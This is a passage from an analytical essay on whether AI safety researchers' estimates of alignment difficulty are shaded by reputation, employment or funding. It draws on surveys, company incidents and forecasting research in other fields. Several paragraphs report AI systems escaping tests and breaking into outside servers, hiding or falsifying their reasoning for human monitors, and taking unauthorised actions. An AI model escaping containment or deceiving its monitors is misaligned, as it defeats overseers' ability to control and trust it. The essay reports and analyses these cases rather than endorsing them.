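| Outcome | A future drastically worse than it could have been, because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted | An existential catastrophe due to AI, including through misuse or war |
| Mean estimate | 40% | 23% |
| Median estimate | 30% | 10% |
| MIRI staff among those who named an employer | 5 of 27 | 1 of 43 |

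The last row explains part of the difference. The five people who told Bensinger that they worked at MIRI gave a mean of 80%, while the 22 who named another employer gave a mean of 27.8%. The mean for all 27 was therefore (5 × 80 + 22 × 27.8) / 27, or about 37%. If only one in 43 had worked at MIRI, as in the earlier survey, and each group's mean had stayed the same, the overall mean would have been (1 × 80 + 42 × 27.8) / 43, or about 29%, which is eight percentage points lower.

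This calculation leaves out the 17 people who did not tell Bensinger where they worked, whose mean was about 45%. Some may have been from MIRI. If the MIRI staff among them averaged 80% and the others 27.8%, five or six of the 17 would have to be from MIRI. That is possible, because Bensinger sent the survey to 17 people there and only five identified themselves. Otherwise, these 17 people were more pessimistic for some other reason, and changing MIRI's share would close less of the gap.

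The two surveys' medians are harder to reconcile than their means, because a few very high answers can raise a mean a lot but affect a median much less. Even among people who named an employer other than MIRI, the median in Bensinger's survey was 26%, compared with 10% for the whole of the earlier survey.

### What could explain the rest of the gap

Once we adjust for MIRI's share, the means differ by about six points. If individual answers varied about as much as they did in the 2026 survey, chance would produce a difference at least this large around three times in ten.

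However, the two surveys covered different risks, which should have made the earlier survey's estimates higher. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett included misuse and war, while Bensinger asked only about AI that didn't do what its deployers wanted. The median respondent in the earlier survey thought that if AI caused a catastrophe, there was a 50% chance it would involve misaligned systems of the kinds described in three well-known scenarios. Halving that survey's 23% mean gives a rough figure of 12% for misalignment alone, about 17 points below Bensinger's adjusted mean. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large. The true figure may be higher than 12%, because people who thought a catastrophe likely may also have been more inclined to attribute it to misalignment.

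Bensinger's wording may have raised answers by more than the narrower topic lowered them. A future can be "drastically less" valuable than it could have been and still be very good. One respondent who answered 50% counted futures in which nobody ever builds sufficiently advanced AI, and said a narrower reading would lower the answer to about 15%. If one in five respondents had made a similar choice, the mean would have risen by seven points.

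The way people entered their answers could matter too. Bensinger let respondents type any probability. The other team gave them a list of 33 options starting at 0.0001%. Fourteen options were below 10%, two were above 90%, and the middle one was 20%. Bensinger argued that a list like this makes low answers look more normal. The list could also have let people who thought the risk was very low say so precisely.

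He also said his respondents might have leaned towards the answer they thought he wanted. They could have known that he worked at MIRI and considered the risk high, and some had followed an online argument in which he criticised a low estimate. He removed names before publishing the data, so at least some respondents had identified themselves to him. Adjusting their answers to please him would be a form of shading aimed at the surveyor.

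The two surveys can't show how large this effect was, because the surveyor, wording, format and mailing list all changed at once. Measuring it would require randomly varying the surveyor's apparent identity while keeping everything else the same. None of these surveys did that or randomly varied whether people answered anonymously. Field used random assignment only to decide which passage about AI each person read.

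Bensinger also asked how likely harm from too little technical safety research was. The mean answer was 30% and the median was 20%. This question can understate pessimism about the difficulty of alignment, because he told respondents to compare the future they expected with one in which humanity had made an enormous research effort, such as 10,000 top researchers working for 200 years. Someone who thinks alignment is impossible should give a low answer, because even that effort would not help. One respondent who answered 26% to this question and 66% to the other said the difference was partly because alignment might be impossible to solve.

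### Private answers and public statements

If pessimism earns credibility, people should sound gloomier in public than in private. The evidence is thin, and some of it suggests the opposite. A researcher who collected estimates of AI risk found that Bensinger's results were around the fourth highest of about 15, although most of the earlier figures came from people at the same organisations. Many of those people had given their estimates publicly, so they seem to have sounded more hopeful under their own names. But three earlier anonymous surveys had also produced lower figures than Bensinger's, so anonymity is unlikely to be the main explanation.

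Bensinger had expected public estimates to be lower. He thought that someone who calls a risk unlikely but worth attention sounds like a careful scientist, while someone who calls it likely sounds like a crackpot. Another researcher described feeling this pressure and noticing that they gave unusually low probabilities of advanced AI arriving within ten years when they expected high ones to put the listener off. They had also felt uneasy about answering 65% in the August 2020 survey on questions where they expected reputable colleagues to say 10%, though they gave their real numbers. This is one person's recollection, but it is a first-hand account of shading estimates towards seeming less alarmed.

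Bensinger also overestimated safety researchers' pessimism when he predicted that at least 80% of those at five leading organisations would see more than a 10% chance of serious harm from unsolved technical problems. On his closest survey question, only 11 of the 19 respondents from those organisations (58%) did, which he thought partly reflected changes in the field since he first made the prediction in 2017. Other people underestimated researchers' pessimism, unlike AE Studio's respondents, who overestimated that of their colleagues. In *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey*, where readers guessed the results in advance, one expected MIRI staff to give a mean of about 50%, but the actual mean was 80%.

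A more recent comparison seems to fit the claim better. In 2026, Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to show compassion for all sentient beings, put a series of statements to 14 researchers privately and then to the wider community in polls on the Effective Altruism Forum. CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* reports that 84% of forum voters agreed that deceptive AIs would be able to hide unwanted behaviour from tools that examine their inner workings. The researchers were almost evenly split, and one thought that reasonable precautions would make such hiding unlikely.

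But the two groups were made up of different people, so the gap could reflect knowledge of the subject just as easily as the setting. According to one commenter, about five of the 14 researchers worked mainly on animal welfare or the sentience of digital minds, which makes them an unusual sample of alignment experts. When CaML asked whether research on preventing AI from causing suffering on an enormous scale was on track, both groups leaned towards no, and the private group was hardly more optimistic than the forum voters. Only three of 73 forum voters agreed, and some respondents said it was hard to tell what progress in that area would look like.

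### Why answers differ between employers

In Bensinger's data, the mean estimate was 80% at MIRI and about 21% at OpenAI. Selection and persuasion could produce this gap even if nobody was saying what their colleagues wanted to hear. They could also explain why estimates rose among people who moved to the Bay Area. The MIRI figure comes from five people answering a colleague's questions, so it is the result most likely to have been influenced by who ran the survey.

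It would help to follow the same people over time. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett did something similar when they asked respondents how their view of one scenario, in which a single hostile AI system quickly becomes powerful enough to dominate the world, had changed since their first year in the field. Of those who answered, 69% said they now thought it less likely. If working in the field steadily pushed people towards its most famous fear, most of them should have said it seemed more likely. But the result depends on memory, and some respondents may have lowered this probability only because they had come to expect a different kind of catastrophe first.

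Surveys of current researchers also miss people who have left. Transformer reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit an AI safety job in December 2025 because he expected existing strategies to be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. A month later David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Researchers who become more hopeful and stay, as Dalrymple did, lower the average in the next survey, but those who leave can raise it. If half of 100 researchers put the risk at 10% and half at 40%, the average is 25%. If 25 of the more hopeful researchers then leave because they think they are no longer needed, the average rises to 30%, even though nobody has become more pessimistic.

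## Whether pessimism shows independence from the AI industry

Garriga-Alonso gave up a job because he had become hopeful, but Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 for the opposite reason. Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. His resignation post accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he never owned them.

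This sacrifice is a better sign of independence than anything Coxon could have written. Someone who only wanted to look independent could have waited two months, kept the shares and published the same post. Coxon did gain an audience, as his post had more than 115 million views within days. He also still owns shares in OpenAI, though he criticised that company too. His resignation makes it hard to argue that he doesn't believe in the danger, but it doesn't show that he is right about it.

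### What an employee can lose

Most company researchers who call alignment hard keep their jobs, so it is less obvious what the statement costs them. One person's remarks rarely change the value of a very large company, so the bigger risk is losing a salary and unvested shares. If a researcher has $2 million in unvested shares, a blunt public statement that raises the chance of dismissal by one percentage point creates an expected loss of $20,000. If it raises the chance by 20 points, the expected loss is $400,000. The same statement is therefore a more costly signal at a company that is more likely to dismiss the researcher for it.

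Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 probably changed these incentives in both directions. Employees who can sell their shares on the public market have more reason to care about the share price, but those who have already sold have less. Each of the seven co-founders sold about $280 million of stock at the listing, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). With that much cash, they do not need their jobs, although they probably still own far more stock than they sold.

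Anthropic employees seem to risk fairly little by calling alignment hard. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that two team leaders there publicly backed parts of Coxon's post. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

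If a company lets its alignment lead say this, the statement is weak evidence that he would defy the company over something it cared about more, though it can still be good evidence of what he believes. Hubinger's estimate of around 10% is also a fairly ordinary view, even if an audience admires him for stating it. Nolan compares it with a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly severe from losing control of AI. Hubinger's estimate is gloomier than this comparison suggests, however, because it covers only ten years.

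Marks also wrote that more senior employees are more concerned. Senior employees usually own more stock, so if owning stock made people play down the danger, we would expect them to be less concerned. However, they may also know more about unreleased models and fear dismissal less. Marks was also giving an impression rather than survey results.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to the company, an investigation found they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and gave few other details.

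The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, an independent nonprofit that tests AI systems, but that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought METR in after a group of its AI agents escaped from a test in July and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Balesni had been doing "cross-company work" on OpenAI's commitments to keep AI possible to monitor, and the researchers wrote in their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

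Both accounts could be partly true, because someone can break a rule about sharing information in the belief that safety requires it. Outsiders can't judge which account is closer to the truth without knowing what the three shared and with whom. But neither side says that OpenAI fired anyone for being pessimistic about alignment. Passing information to people outside a team or company is probably riskier than publishing a gloomy estimate.

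The dismissals could still affect what other employees say about alignment. The three researchers feared that communications about their firing had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. If the researchers are right, silence from OpenAI's staff is now weaker evidence that they are unworried. Suppose that 60 of a company's 100 safety researchers think alignment is off track, and 30 of them say so in public. Of the 70 who say nothing, 43% are worried. If fear of dismissal then reduces the number who speak to six, 57% of the 94 who say nothing are worried. An outsider counting public statements would think concern had fallen by four fifths, even though nobody had changed their mind.

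### Anonymous and named employees

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios in November, reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed anyone could safely release their strongest internal models. The article drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They said the models had become difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for human monitors. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use and whether to train new ones at all. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

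OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it may hold back even when this hurts the company. It pointed to a recent model whose early training it had delayed to improve security.

Two dozen people are a small share of two companies with thousands of employees. Reporters also hear mostly from people who want to talk, and a source who knows about a debate may not share the more worried view. The article is therefore good evidence that some people close to the strongest models are seriously worried, but poor evidence of how many are. It is also about whether today's models are safe to release, not how many years alignment research needs.

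An anonymous source can't earn a public reputation for seriousness, so a wish for credibility is a poor explanation of their pessimism. They may have other motives, such as winning an internal argument about a release, and readers can't check their expertise or go back to them later if they were wrong. Hubinger and Marks could gain credit for candour, but they also risked their employer's displeasure, and readers know what they work on. Their statements are therefore better evidence of independence from the employer, though anonymous statements are less likely to be a performance for the public. When both kinds of source express much the same worry, as at Anthropic, readers can rule out more of the discreditable explanations than they could with either kind alone.

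A signature is weaker evidence of independence when many others have signed too. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, so an OpenAI employee takes little risk by signing. The statement warns that AI's abilities might grow faster than people's ability to understand or control it, but it doesn't call alignment very hard, and someone who expected alignment to succeed with a little more time could sign it. The signatures show that concern about speed is widespread, but they are weak evidence that the signatories are independent of the industry or think alignment is very hard.

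### Should safety staff say more in public?

Some people, including Soares, want company safety researchers to be more outspoken. If these researchers think the race to build superintelligence is reckless and that governments should stop everyone, including their own employer, they should say so whenever they discuss their work in public. Otherwise, the argument goes, audiences hear cheerful talk about technical progress and conclude that the scientists have the risks under control. On this view, researchers whose employers forbid even a brief aside of this kind should consider leaving and citing the ban as their reason.

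In 2025, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind argued that the restrictions on speaking publicly were ordinary corporate caution. Large companies let employees talk to journalists only if they trust them not to produce an embarrassing headline, and communications departments often insist on the right to edit podcasts. An employee who ignored these restrictions would probably lose permission to give interviews before losing the job. The researcher expected internal memos to do more good than public statements, and worried that senior managers would come to see safety staff as troublemakers. A former OpenAI researcher disagreed, and recalled being afraid to speak publicly there even when leaving the company would have been no great loss.

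If communications staff screen employees' interviews, they might approve a hopeful one and block a gloomy one. The DeepMind researcher similarly said audiences should assume that anyone representing a large company is not fully speaking their mind. A calm podcast appearance is therefore weak evidence that the speaker is calm, while a gloomy one is stronger evidence that the speaker is worried.

The DeepMind researcher also doubted that even 50 company employees would publicly ask for everyone to be stopped. The 1,171 signatures don't refute this, because they support a much milder request, and the mild wording may be why so many people signed.

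### When talk of danger helps a company

Treating pessimism as a sign of independence assumes that it is bad for AI companies. The AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng argues in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* that warnings of catastrophe can be good for business. Companies that train large models have used such warnings to push for rules that burden competitors, including those that give their models away. Some entrepreneurs have used them to attract investors, arguing that a technology able to destroy the world must be worth a lot. Warnings are also an easy way to get attention, and they let a company present its own product as the safe alternative. People who sell AI compliance services benefit too.

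Ng also describes how an individual might drift towards alarm. Someone makes a mild statement about the dangers of AI, gets some attention or praise, and makes a stronger statement next time. After a few rounds they feel obliged to stay consistent with what they said before. This would explain most of the steps behind the claim about credibility without anyone lying. Ng says he has seen it happen, but gives no examples. He adds that any one person's motives are hard to guess, and that he prefers to argue about policies on their merits. He is also open about strongly favouring open-source AI.

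People often reduce the debate about AI to two camps, one worried about present harms and the other about future catastrophe. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) includes the corporate value of the existential-risk narrative among the complications in that debate. It reports that critics in the first camp say talk of extinction distracts regulators from harms that AI companies already cause and helps those companies recruit.

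Bristow and colleagues also give a reason for caution about such accusations. They think that disagreement about how likely AI is to escape control drives disagreement about whether people who warn of it are acting in good faith. If you think the danger is science fiction, as Ng does, money is an obvious explanation for why well-informed people keep talking about it. As with Pinker's account of pessimists, the suspicion can't help settle the technical disagreement.

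Marketing also explains some warnings much better than others. A company makes its product sound impressive by saying the technology is powerful enough to be dangerous, but not by saying it has no plan for aligning the systems it intends to build. Marks's remark that several developers' models have hacked their way out of test environments will not reassure a business deciding whether to let an AI agent into its computers. Pessimism about the difficulty of alignment is therefore worse advertising than talk of power or even of extinction, although investors who hear only about the power might still pay more.

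Companies may say that AI is very risky, but they seldom ask governments to shut down all AI developers, themselves included. Such a request would be the hardest kind of warning to explain as marketing. Some elected officials have reportedly concluded that the companies don't believe their own warnings. But companies could believe them and still prefer building AI themselves to leaving it to a rival, which is how Coxon described the thinking at Anthropic.

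The companies moved closer to such a request in 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and called for coordinated limits, first among companies in democratic countries and then worldwide. In November, Pachocki also proposed industry-wide limits, with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the shared yardstick (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

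Neither proposal is quite a request to be stopped. Amodei says he does not mean halting training, and that coordination would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A limit that applies to everyone harms a leading company much less than slowing down alone, and might even protect its lead. A long pause by one company while its rivals carried on would be stronger evidence of sincerity. Nolan reports that both companies took steps to pause training while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions, but that OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August.

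Amodei also seems less pessimistic about alignment than the alarm in his essay suggests. He believes an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. Suppose dangerous AI is two years away and a slowdown makes it four. In the lognormal model used earlier, if alignment needs a median of three years, the delay raises the chance of solving it in time from 34% to 61%. If alignment needs a median of 20 years, the delay raises that chance only from 1% to 5%. Amodei's hope for a short delay makes most sense if he expects alignment to take a few years, so a journalist who quoted him as evidence that alignment is very hard would be misreading him.

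### Nonprofits and their funders

Researchers at nonprofits do not have to please an AI company, but they still need money. Donors are unlikely to support alignment research unless they think the problem is hard, so even a nonprofit that is independent of the AI industry has a financial interest in calling it hard. Its pessimism may still be sincere, as may a company's optimism.

That stake doesn't favour unlimited pessimism, because donors also want their money to make a difference. Suppose that dangerous AI is 10 years away and that a grant would halve the time an agenda needs. The lognormal model gives these results:

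| Median years needed without the grant | Chance of success without the grant | Chance with the grant | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 99% | 4 |
| 5 | 76% | 92% | 16 |
| 14 | 37% | 64% | 27 |
| 40 | 8% | 24% | 16 |
| 100 | 1% | 5% | 4 |

An applicant who cared only about getting this grant would claim that the agenda needs about 14 years, which would mean sounding gloomier than they are if they expected it to take five and more hopeful if they expected 40. The best pitch is probably that the field is in trouble but the applicant's own part of the problem is manageable. If many applicants think this way, their proposals will contain general statements that are too gloomy and specific estimates that are too short. A funder who corrected both in the same direction would make one of them worse.

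Funders have a stake as well. A foundation that has hired staff and built a strategy around the danger of AI would have to admit a large mistake if alignment turned out to be easy, and its grantees may suspect that it doesn't want to hear this. Two funders did offer to pay for arguments against their own views. One of them, the Future Fund, was financed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. In September 2022 it announced prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that substantially raised or lowered its estimates, including its 15% probability that AGI, if it arrived by 2070, would lead to a catastrophe through loss of control. Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, collapsed that November, and the fund's staff resigned before the deadline for entries.

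Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, ran a smaller contest on similar questions in 2023 and divided $225,000 among six winning entries. All six argued for less alarm or a later arrival of AGI. Quintin Pope, who launched AI Optimists later that year, won one of the two first prizes for arguing that human evolution provides no evidence that an AI's abilities will suddenly outrun its alignment. Three economists won the other for arguing from low real interest rates that investors did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. Another winner put the chance that AI would become deceptive by default at less than 1%.

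These results count against the idea that the field's main funder won't listen to hopeful people. They are weaker evidence about ordinary grants. A contest that asks people to change the judges' minds makes it safe to disagree, but grant applicants have not been invited to tell a funder that its priorities are mistaken. The judges also said they did not endorse everything in the winning entries. The prize money was about 0.1% of what Coefficient Giving has given to AI groups since January 2024, and a funder's grants are better evidence of its beliefs than the essays it rewards.

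### Whose statements carry the most information

Calvert's result implies that listeners should pay the most attention when speakers go against their known leanings. The table shows what this means for the people who most often comment on alignment.

| Speaker | What their interests favour | What would be most informative |
|---|---|---|
| Company researcher in an approved interview | Hope about the company's methods | Specific doubts about those methods |
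| AI company's chief executive | Talk of powerful products, and limits that also bind rivals | A costly slowdown by that company alone |
| Alignment nonprofit or campaigner for a pause | The view that alignment is hard | Optimism about alignment |
| Researcher applying for a grant | A field in trouble and a manageable agenda | A very long estimate for their own agenda |
| Funder of alignment research | The view that its cause still needs money | Moving money to another cause |

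Pessimism is probably most informative when it comes from a company researcher who names the methods they work on, has something to lose and isn't asking for a bigger budget. Marks's remark that current methods only nudge AI towards better behaviour nearly meets these conditions, although a larger safety team would presumably suit him. Optimism is most informative when it comes from someone whose job depends on the problem being hard. When Garriga-Alonso quit, he gave up an income that a gloomier view would have justified, much as Coxon gave up shares. What each gave up suggests that he believed what he said, but they reached opposite conclusions, so at least one of them was mistaken.

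An academic with no money at stake has no obvious bias for a listener to correct for, so the credibility of their statements depends on how much they know about the subject. Their knowledge can be seriously limited when the strongest models are inside the companies and the people who have studied them need permission to talk.

Very few of these speakers have said how long they expect their own research to take. Hubinger gave a probability of extinction, Coxon warned about the end of the decade, and Amodei said how long a useful delay would be. A funder could privately ask company researchers how many years their agendas need. These researchers have an interest in giving a short answer, so a long one would be better evidence than another public statement that alignment is hard.

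## How researchers and forecasters in other fields misjudge and shade their estimates

A company researcher who privately gives a short estimate may well believe it. In many fields, people in charge of a project expect it to go better than it does, even when they gain nothing from the mistake. This optimism about one's own project is the main reason to think that pessimism about alignment is a correction. Nobody has measured it in alignment research, but researchers in medicine and psychology have measured it well. Evidence from economists, stock analysts and climate scientists addresses a separate question, whether concern for reputation biases expert forecasts and in which direction.

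### Clinical investigators and their own trials

Clinical trials are a good place to look for researchers' optimism about their own work, because investigators register a target number of patients and a completion date before they start. For *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (2022), Benjamin, Hey and colleagues emailed the scientists in charge of 4,443 newly registered trials. The 740 who replied gave the probability that their own trial would find a statistically significant benefit, recruit all its patients, and finish collecting its main data on time, and the team then waited for the outcomes.

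| Outcome | Trials with a known outcome | Average forecast | How often it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistically significant benefit | 104 | 59.6% | 43.3% |
| Full recruitment | 281 | 78.8% | 42.7% |
| Completion on time | 536 | 72.2% | 13.4% |

The investigators were somewhat too optimistic about the trials' results and far too optimistic about the schedule. Of the trials they thought more likely than not to finish on time, 86% finished late. Answering 50% to every question would have been more accurate than the investigators' forecasts of recruitment and timing, and about as accurate as their forecasts of results.

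The few investigators who were very doubtful about recruitment or timing made better forecasts than those who gave moderate answers. This is only limited support for the view that pessimists are more realistic, because when nearly seven in eight trials finish late, anyone who always expects delay will score well, even if they know nothing about the trial.

The investigators' forecasts did contain some information about whether treatments would work. Given one trial that succeeded and one that failed, the forecasts would have ranked the pair correctly about three times in four. Forecasts of timing would have ranked pairs correctly only 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Experts can apparently judge whether an idea is good much better than they can judge whether their plan for testing it will fall behind schedule.

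Only one in six investigators replied. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that some of those who did may have given hopeful answers to project confidence, so part of the gap could be shading. They also mention an earlier study of neurologists in which people working on a trial were no more optimistic about the treatment than independent experts. If that is typical, the whole field shares some of the optimism about results, and a funder could not avoid it by asking a researcher's colleagues.

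### Why people expect to finish too soon

Psychologists use the term "planning fallacy" for confidently expecting a project to go as planned while knowing that most similar projects have run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would submit their honours theses. On average the students predicted 34 days and took 55. They also predicted a date assuming everything went as badly as possible, and fewer than half met it.

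Shading does not seem to explain this optimism. In a second study, Buehler and colleagues told some students that researchers would check how accurate their predictions were, and these students were just as optimistic as the rest. They expected to finish academic tasks such as essays in about 6 days and took about 11. At least one other experiment reportedly found no optimism when people predicted anonymously, so wanting to make a good impression may matter in some settings. A later paper, *Backward planning*, cites evidence of the same error in personal, academic and work tasks.

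The main cause seems to be that people predict by imagining how they will do the work. Buehler and colleagues recorded students thinking aloud as they made predictions. About 71% of their thoughts were plans for the project, 7% were about past projects, and 3% were about possible problems. A plan usually describes each step working, so a prediction based on it is close to a best case.

People also find reasons to disregard their past experience. In another study, students about to do a one-hour computer exercise recalled that they usually finished assignments about a day before the deadline, but still predicted they would finish this one several days early. The bias disappeared only among students who also had to describe how the exercise might take as long as their assignments usually did. Students tended to blame their own late work on temporary circumstances specific to that project. An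 alignment researcher whose last agenda stalled could similarly blame a lost grant or an unsuitable model and expect the next agenda to avoid the problem.

The computer exercise was compulsory, but researchers usually choose their projects, and choosing adds another error. Suppose that five agendas would each take 10 years. A researcher estimates each one without bias, but with errors large enough that about a third of the estimates are off by a factor of more than 1.65. The shortest of the five estimates will typically be about 5.6 years. If the researcher joins that agenda because it looks quickest, they will think it has a 72% chance of succeeding within 10 years, when the real chance in the lognormal model is 50%. They are too optimistic because they picked the agenda whose time they had underestimated most, even though they made every estimate honestly. The effect is smaller if the agendas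 really differ, because the one that looks quickest is then more likely to be quick.

The same arithmetic applies to critics. The longest of the five estimates is typically about 18 years, so a critic who writes about whichever agenda looks most hopeless will tend to judge it too harshly.

### Outsiders can overcorrect

Buehler and colleagues also asked other students to predict when particular people would finish the computer exercise. The people doing the exercise expected to take 5.5 days on average and took 6.8, while the observers predicted 8.5. The observers thought much more about obstacles and past lateness, but they overestimated the time by slightly more than the people doing the exercise underestimated it. Even observers who saw only the other person's plans, not their record, predicted 8 days.

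This weakens the case for treating all pessimism as a correction. An agenda's leader is like the students doing the exercise, so a funder has good reason to think the leader's estimate is too short. Someone at MIRI who dismisses another team's agenda is more like the observers, and may already have allowed for delay, perhaps too much. An hour-long exercise is weak evidence of how large either error would be in alignment research.

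Correcting the bias also did not make individual predictions more accurate. The students who had to connect the exercise with their past work were right on average, because those who had become too pessimistic offset those who were still too optimistic. Their typical error was still about two days, the same as everyone else's. A funder who supports many agendas would benefit from estimates that are right on average, but one choosing between two agendas might choose no better than before.

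### Economists who stand out from the consensus

The students had little reputation at stake, whereas professional forecasters may earn money or status from the forecast itself. Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, modelled economists whose employers value both accuracy and the publicity that goes to whoever comes closest. Suppose that 100 economists all believe that growth has a 50% chance of being 2%, a 25% chance of being 1% and a 25% chance of being 3%. If only accuracy counts, they all predict 2%. If only publicity counts, they spread out until 50 predict 2%, 25 predict 1% and 25 predict 3%, so they appear to disagree although they all believe the same thing. Someone who predicts 3% is half as likely to be right as someone who predicts 2%, but would share the publicity with half as many people.

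Laster and colleagues compared this prediction with 1,197 forecasts of American economic growth that 129 firms gave to the newsletter Blue Chip Economic Indicators between 1976 and 1995. Forecasts from independent forecasters, who have the most to gain from publicity, differed from the consensus by an average of 0.82 percentage points. The average difference was 0.37 points for economists at industrial companies, which use forecasts mainly for their own planning. Neither group leaned noticeably towards high or low growth. Of the 38 firms that contributed most often, only one beat the consensus over the whole period.

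Mitchell and Pearce found a similar pattern among economists who forecast interest and exchange rates for the Wall Street Journal. If alignment researchers behaved the same way, the most quotable estimates would be the least reliable, but the average of all estimates might be about right. That balance depends on forecasters being able to win attention at either end of the range, and on the government publishing a growth figure each year that settles who was right. No such figure exists for alignment, so researchers can get credit for a forecast only when they make it. If audiences think only long estimates are serious, researchers have no incentive to give short ones.

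In *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* (2002), Lamont found that economists make more radical and less accurate forecasts as they become established. According to The University of Chicago Magazine's *The Numbers Game* (1996), he used *Business Week* forecasts from 1971 to 1992 by 118 economists and 15 computer models. With each extra ten years of experience, economists' forecasts of growth, which was often only 2% or 3%, moved another 0.22 percentage points from the consensus. The change was greatest among 11 forecasters who had founded consulting firms in their own names, while those who stayed with one employer changed little.

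*Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) contradicts Lamont's result with data from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, and suggests that a difference in the two surveys' methods could explain both findings. The Philadelphia survey does not publish forecasters' names next to their numbers, so one plausible explanation is that economists take distinctive positions mainly where doing so can bring them publicity. That pattern would be a clearer sign of shading than anything in the surveys of alignment researchers.

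Seniority seems to matter among stock analysts too. In *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, Hong, Kubik and Solomon (1998) found that older analysts stray further from the consensus than younger ones, who are more likely to leave the profession after a bold forecast. Newcomers to alignment may likewise stay close to what they think the consensus is, and AE Studio's survey suggests they would think it gloomier than it is.

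### Stock analysts who gain from optimism

Stock analysts predict companies' profits, and they often work for brokerages that earn fees by helping those companies sell shares, which is easier with an optimistic forecast. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, followed about 12,000 analysts at 600 American brokerages from 1983 to 2000 to see who moved to more or less prestigious firms.

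Extremely accurate analysts were about 52% more likely than others to move up, and extremely inaccurate ones were about 62% more likely to move down. But among equally accurate analysts, those who were usually more optimistic than the consensus were 90% more likely to move up and 38% less likely to move down. These are relative figures, so if 2% of analysts normally moved up in a given year, 3.8% of the optimists would. Accuracy mattered less when an analyst's employer was selling shares in the company the analyst covered, and during the stock market boom of the late 1990s.

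This is unusually good evidence for the first step in the claim about pessimism, that audiences give forecasters credit for the direction of their forecasts as well as the quality, although here the credit went to optimists. It is weaker evidence that analysts changed their forecasts to get that credit. Brokerages might have promoted people who were optimistic by nature, and analysts may prefer to follow companies they already like. Investors would be reading forecasts that were too high in any of these cases.

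The reward can also switch between optimism and pessimism within a year. Research from after the regulatory reforms of the early 2000s found that bank analysts made better career moves if their last forecast before a company's results was pessimistic, apparently because it gave the company a target it could beat. An alignment team could face a similar switch if it promised rapid progress to win a grant and then lowered expectations before reporting its results.

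### Climate scientists and restraint

After reviewing earlier predictions, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argue in *Climate change prediction* (2013) that climate scientists have more often understated the effects of warming than exaggerated them, despite frequent accusations of exaggeration. They call this understatement "erring on the side of least drama". Their examples include predictions of Arctic ozone loss and of the possible break-up of the West Antarctic ice sheet. They suggest that scientists understate dangers partly because their profession values restraint, moderation and a dispassionate manner, so a dramatic prediction can look unscientific even when the evidence supports it.

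Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that scientists have sometimes predicted too much change, though less often. Their explanation is more speculative than Hong and Kubik's evidence on careers, because they do not compare scientists who had more to lose by sounding dramatic with those who had less. Scientists may also leave a poorly understood process out of a projection because they cannot calculate its effect, which would make the projection too mild even if no one was worried about their reputation. The argument continues in articles such as Scientific American's *Scientists Have Been Underestimating the Pace of Climate Change* and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Is scientific reticence hindering climate understanding?* (2025).

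A taste for restraint would lower an alignment researcher's p(doom), because restrained scientists avoid predicting catastrophe, but it would lengthen their estimate of the time to success, because they also avoid promising a breakthrough. Bensinger expected researchers to understate AI risk in public in order to sound like careful scientists. The same researchers could therefore also overstate how long their work will take.

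### Which of these cases alignment resembles

Reputation seems to bend forecasts in different ways in these three professions because their audiences want different things.

| Experts | Audience | What the audience seems to reward | Likely effect on estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
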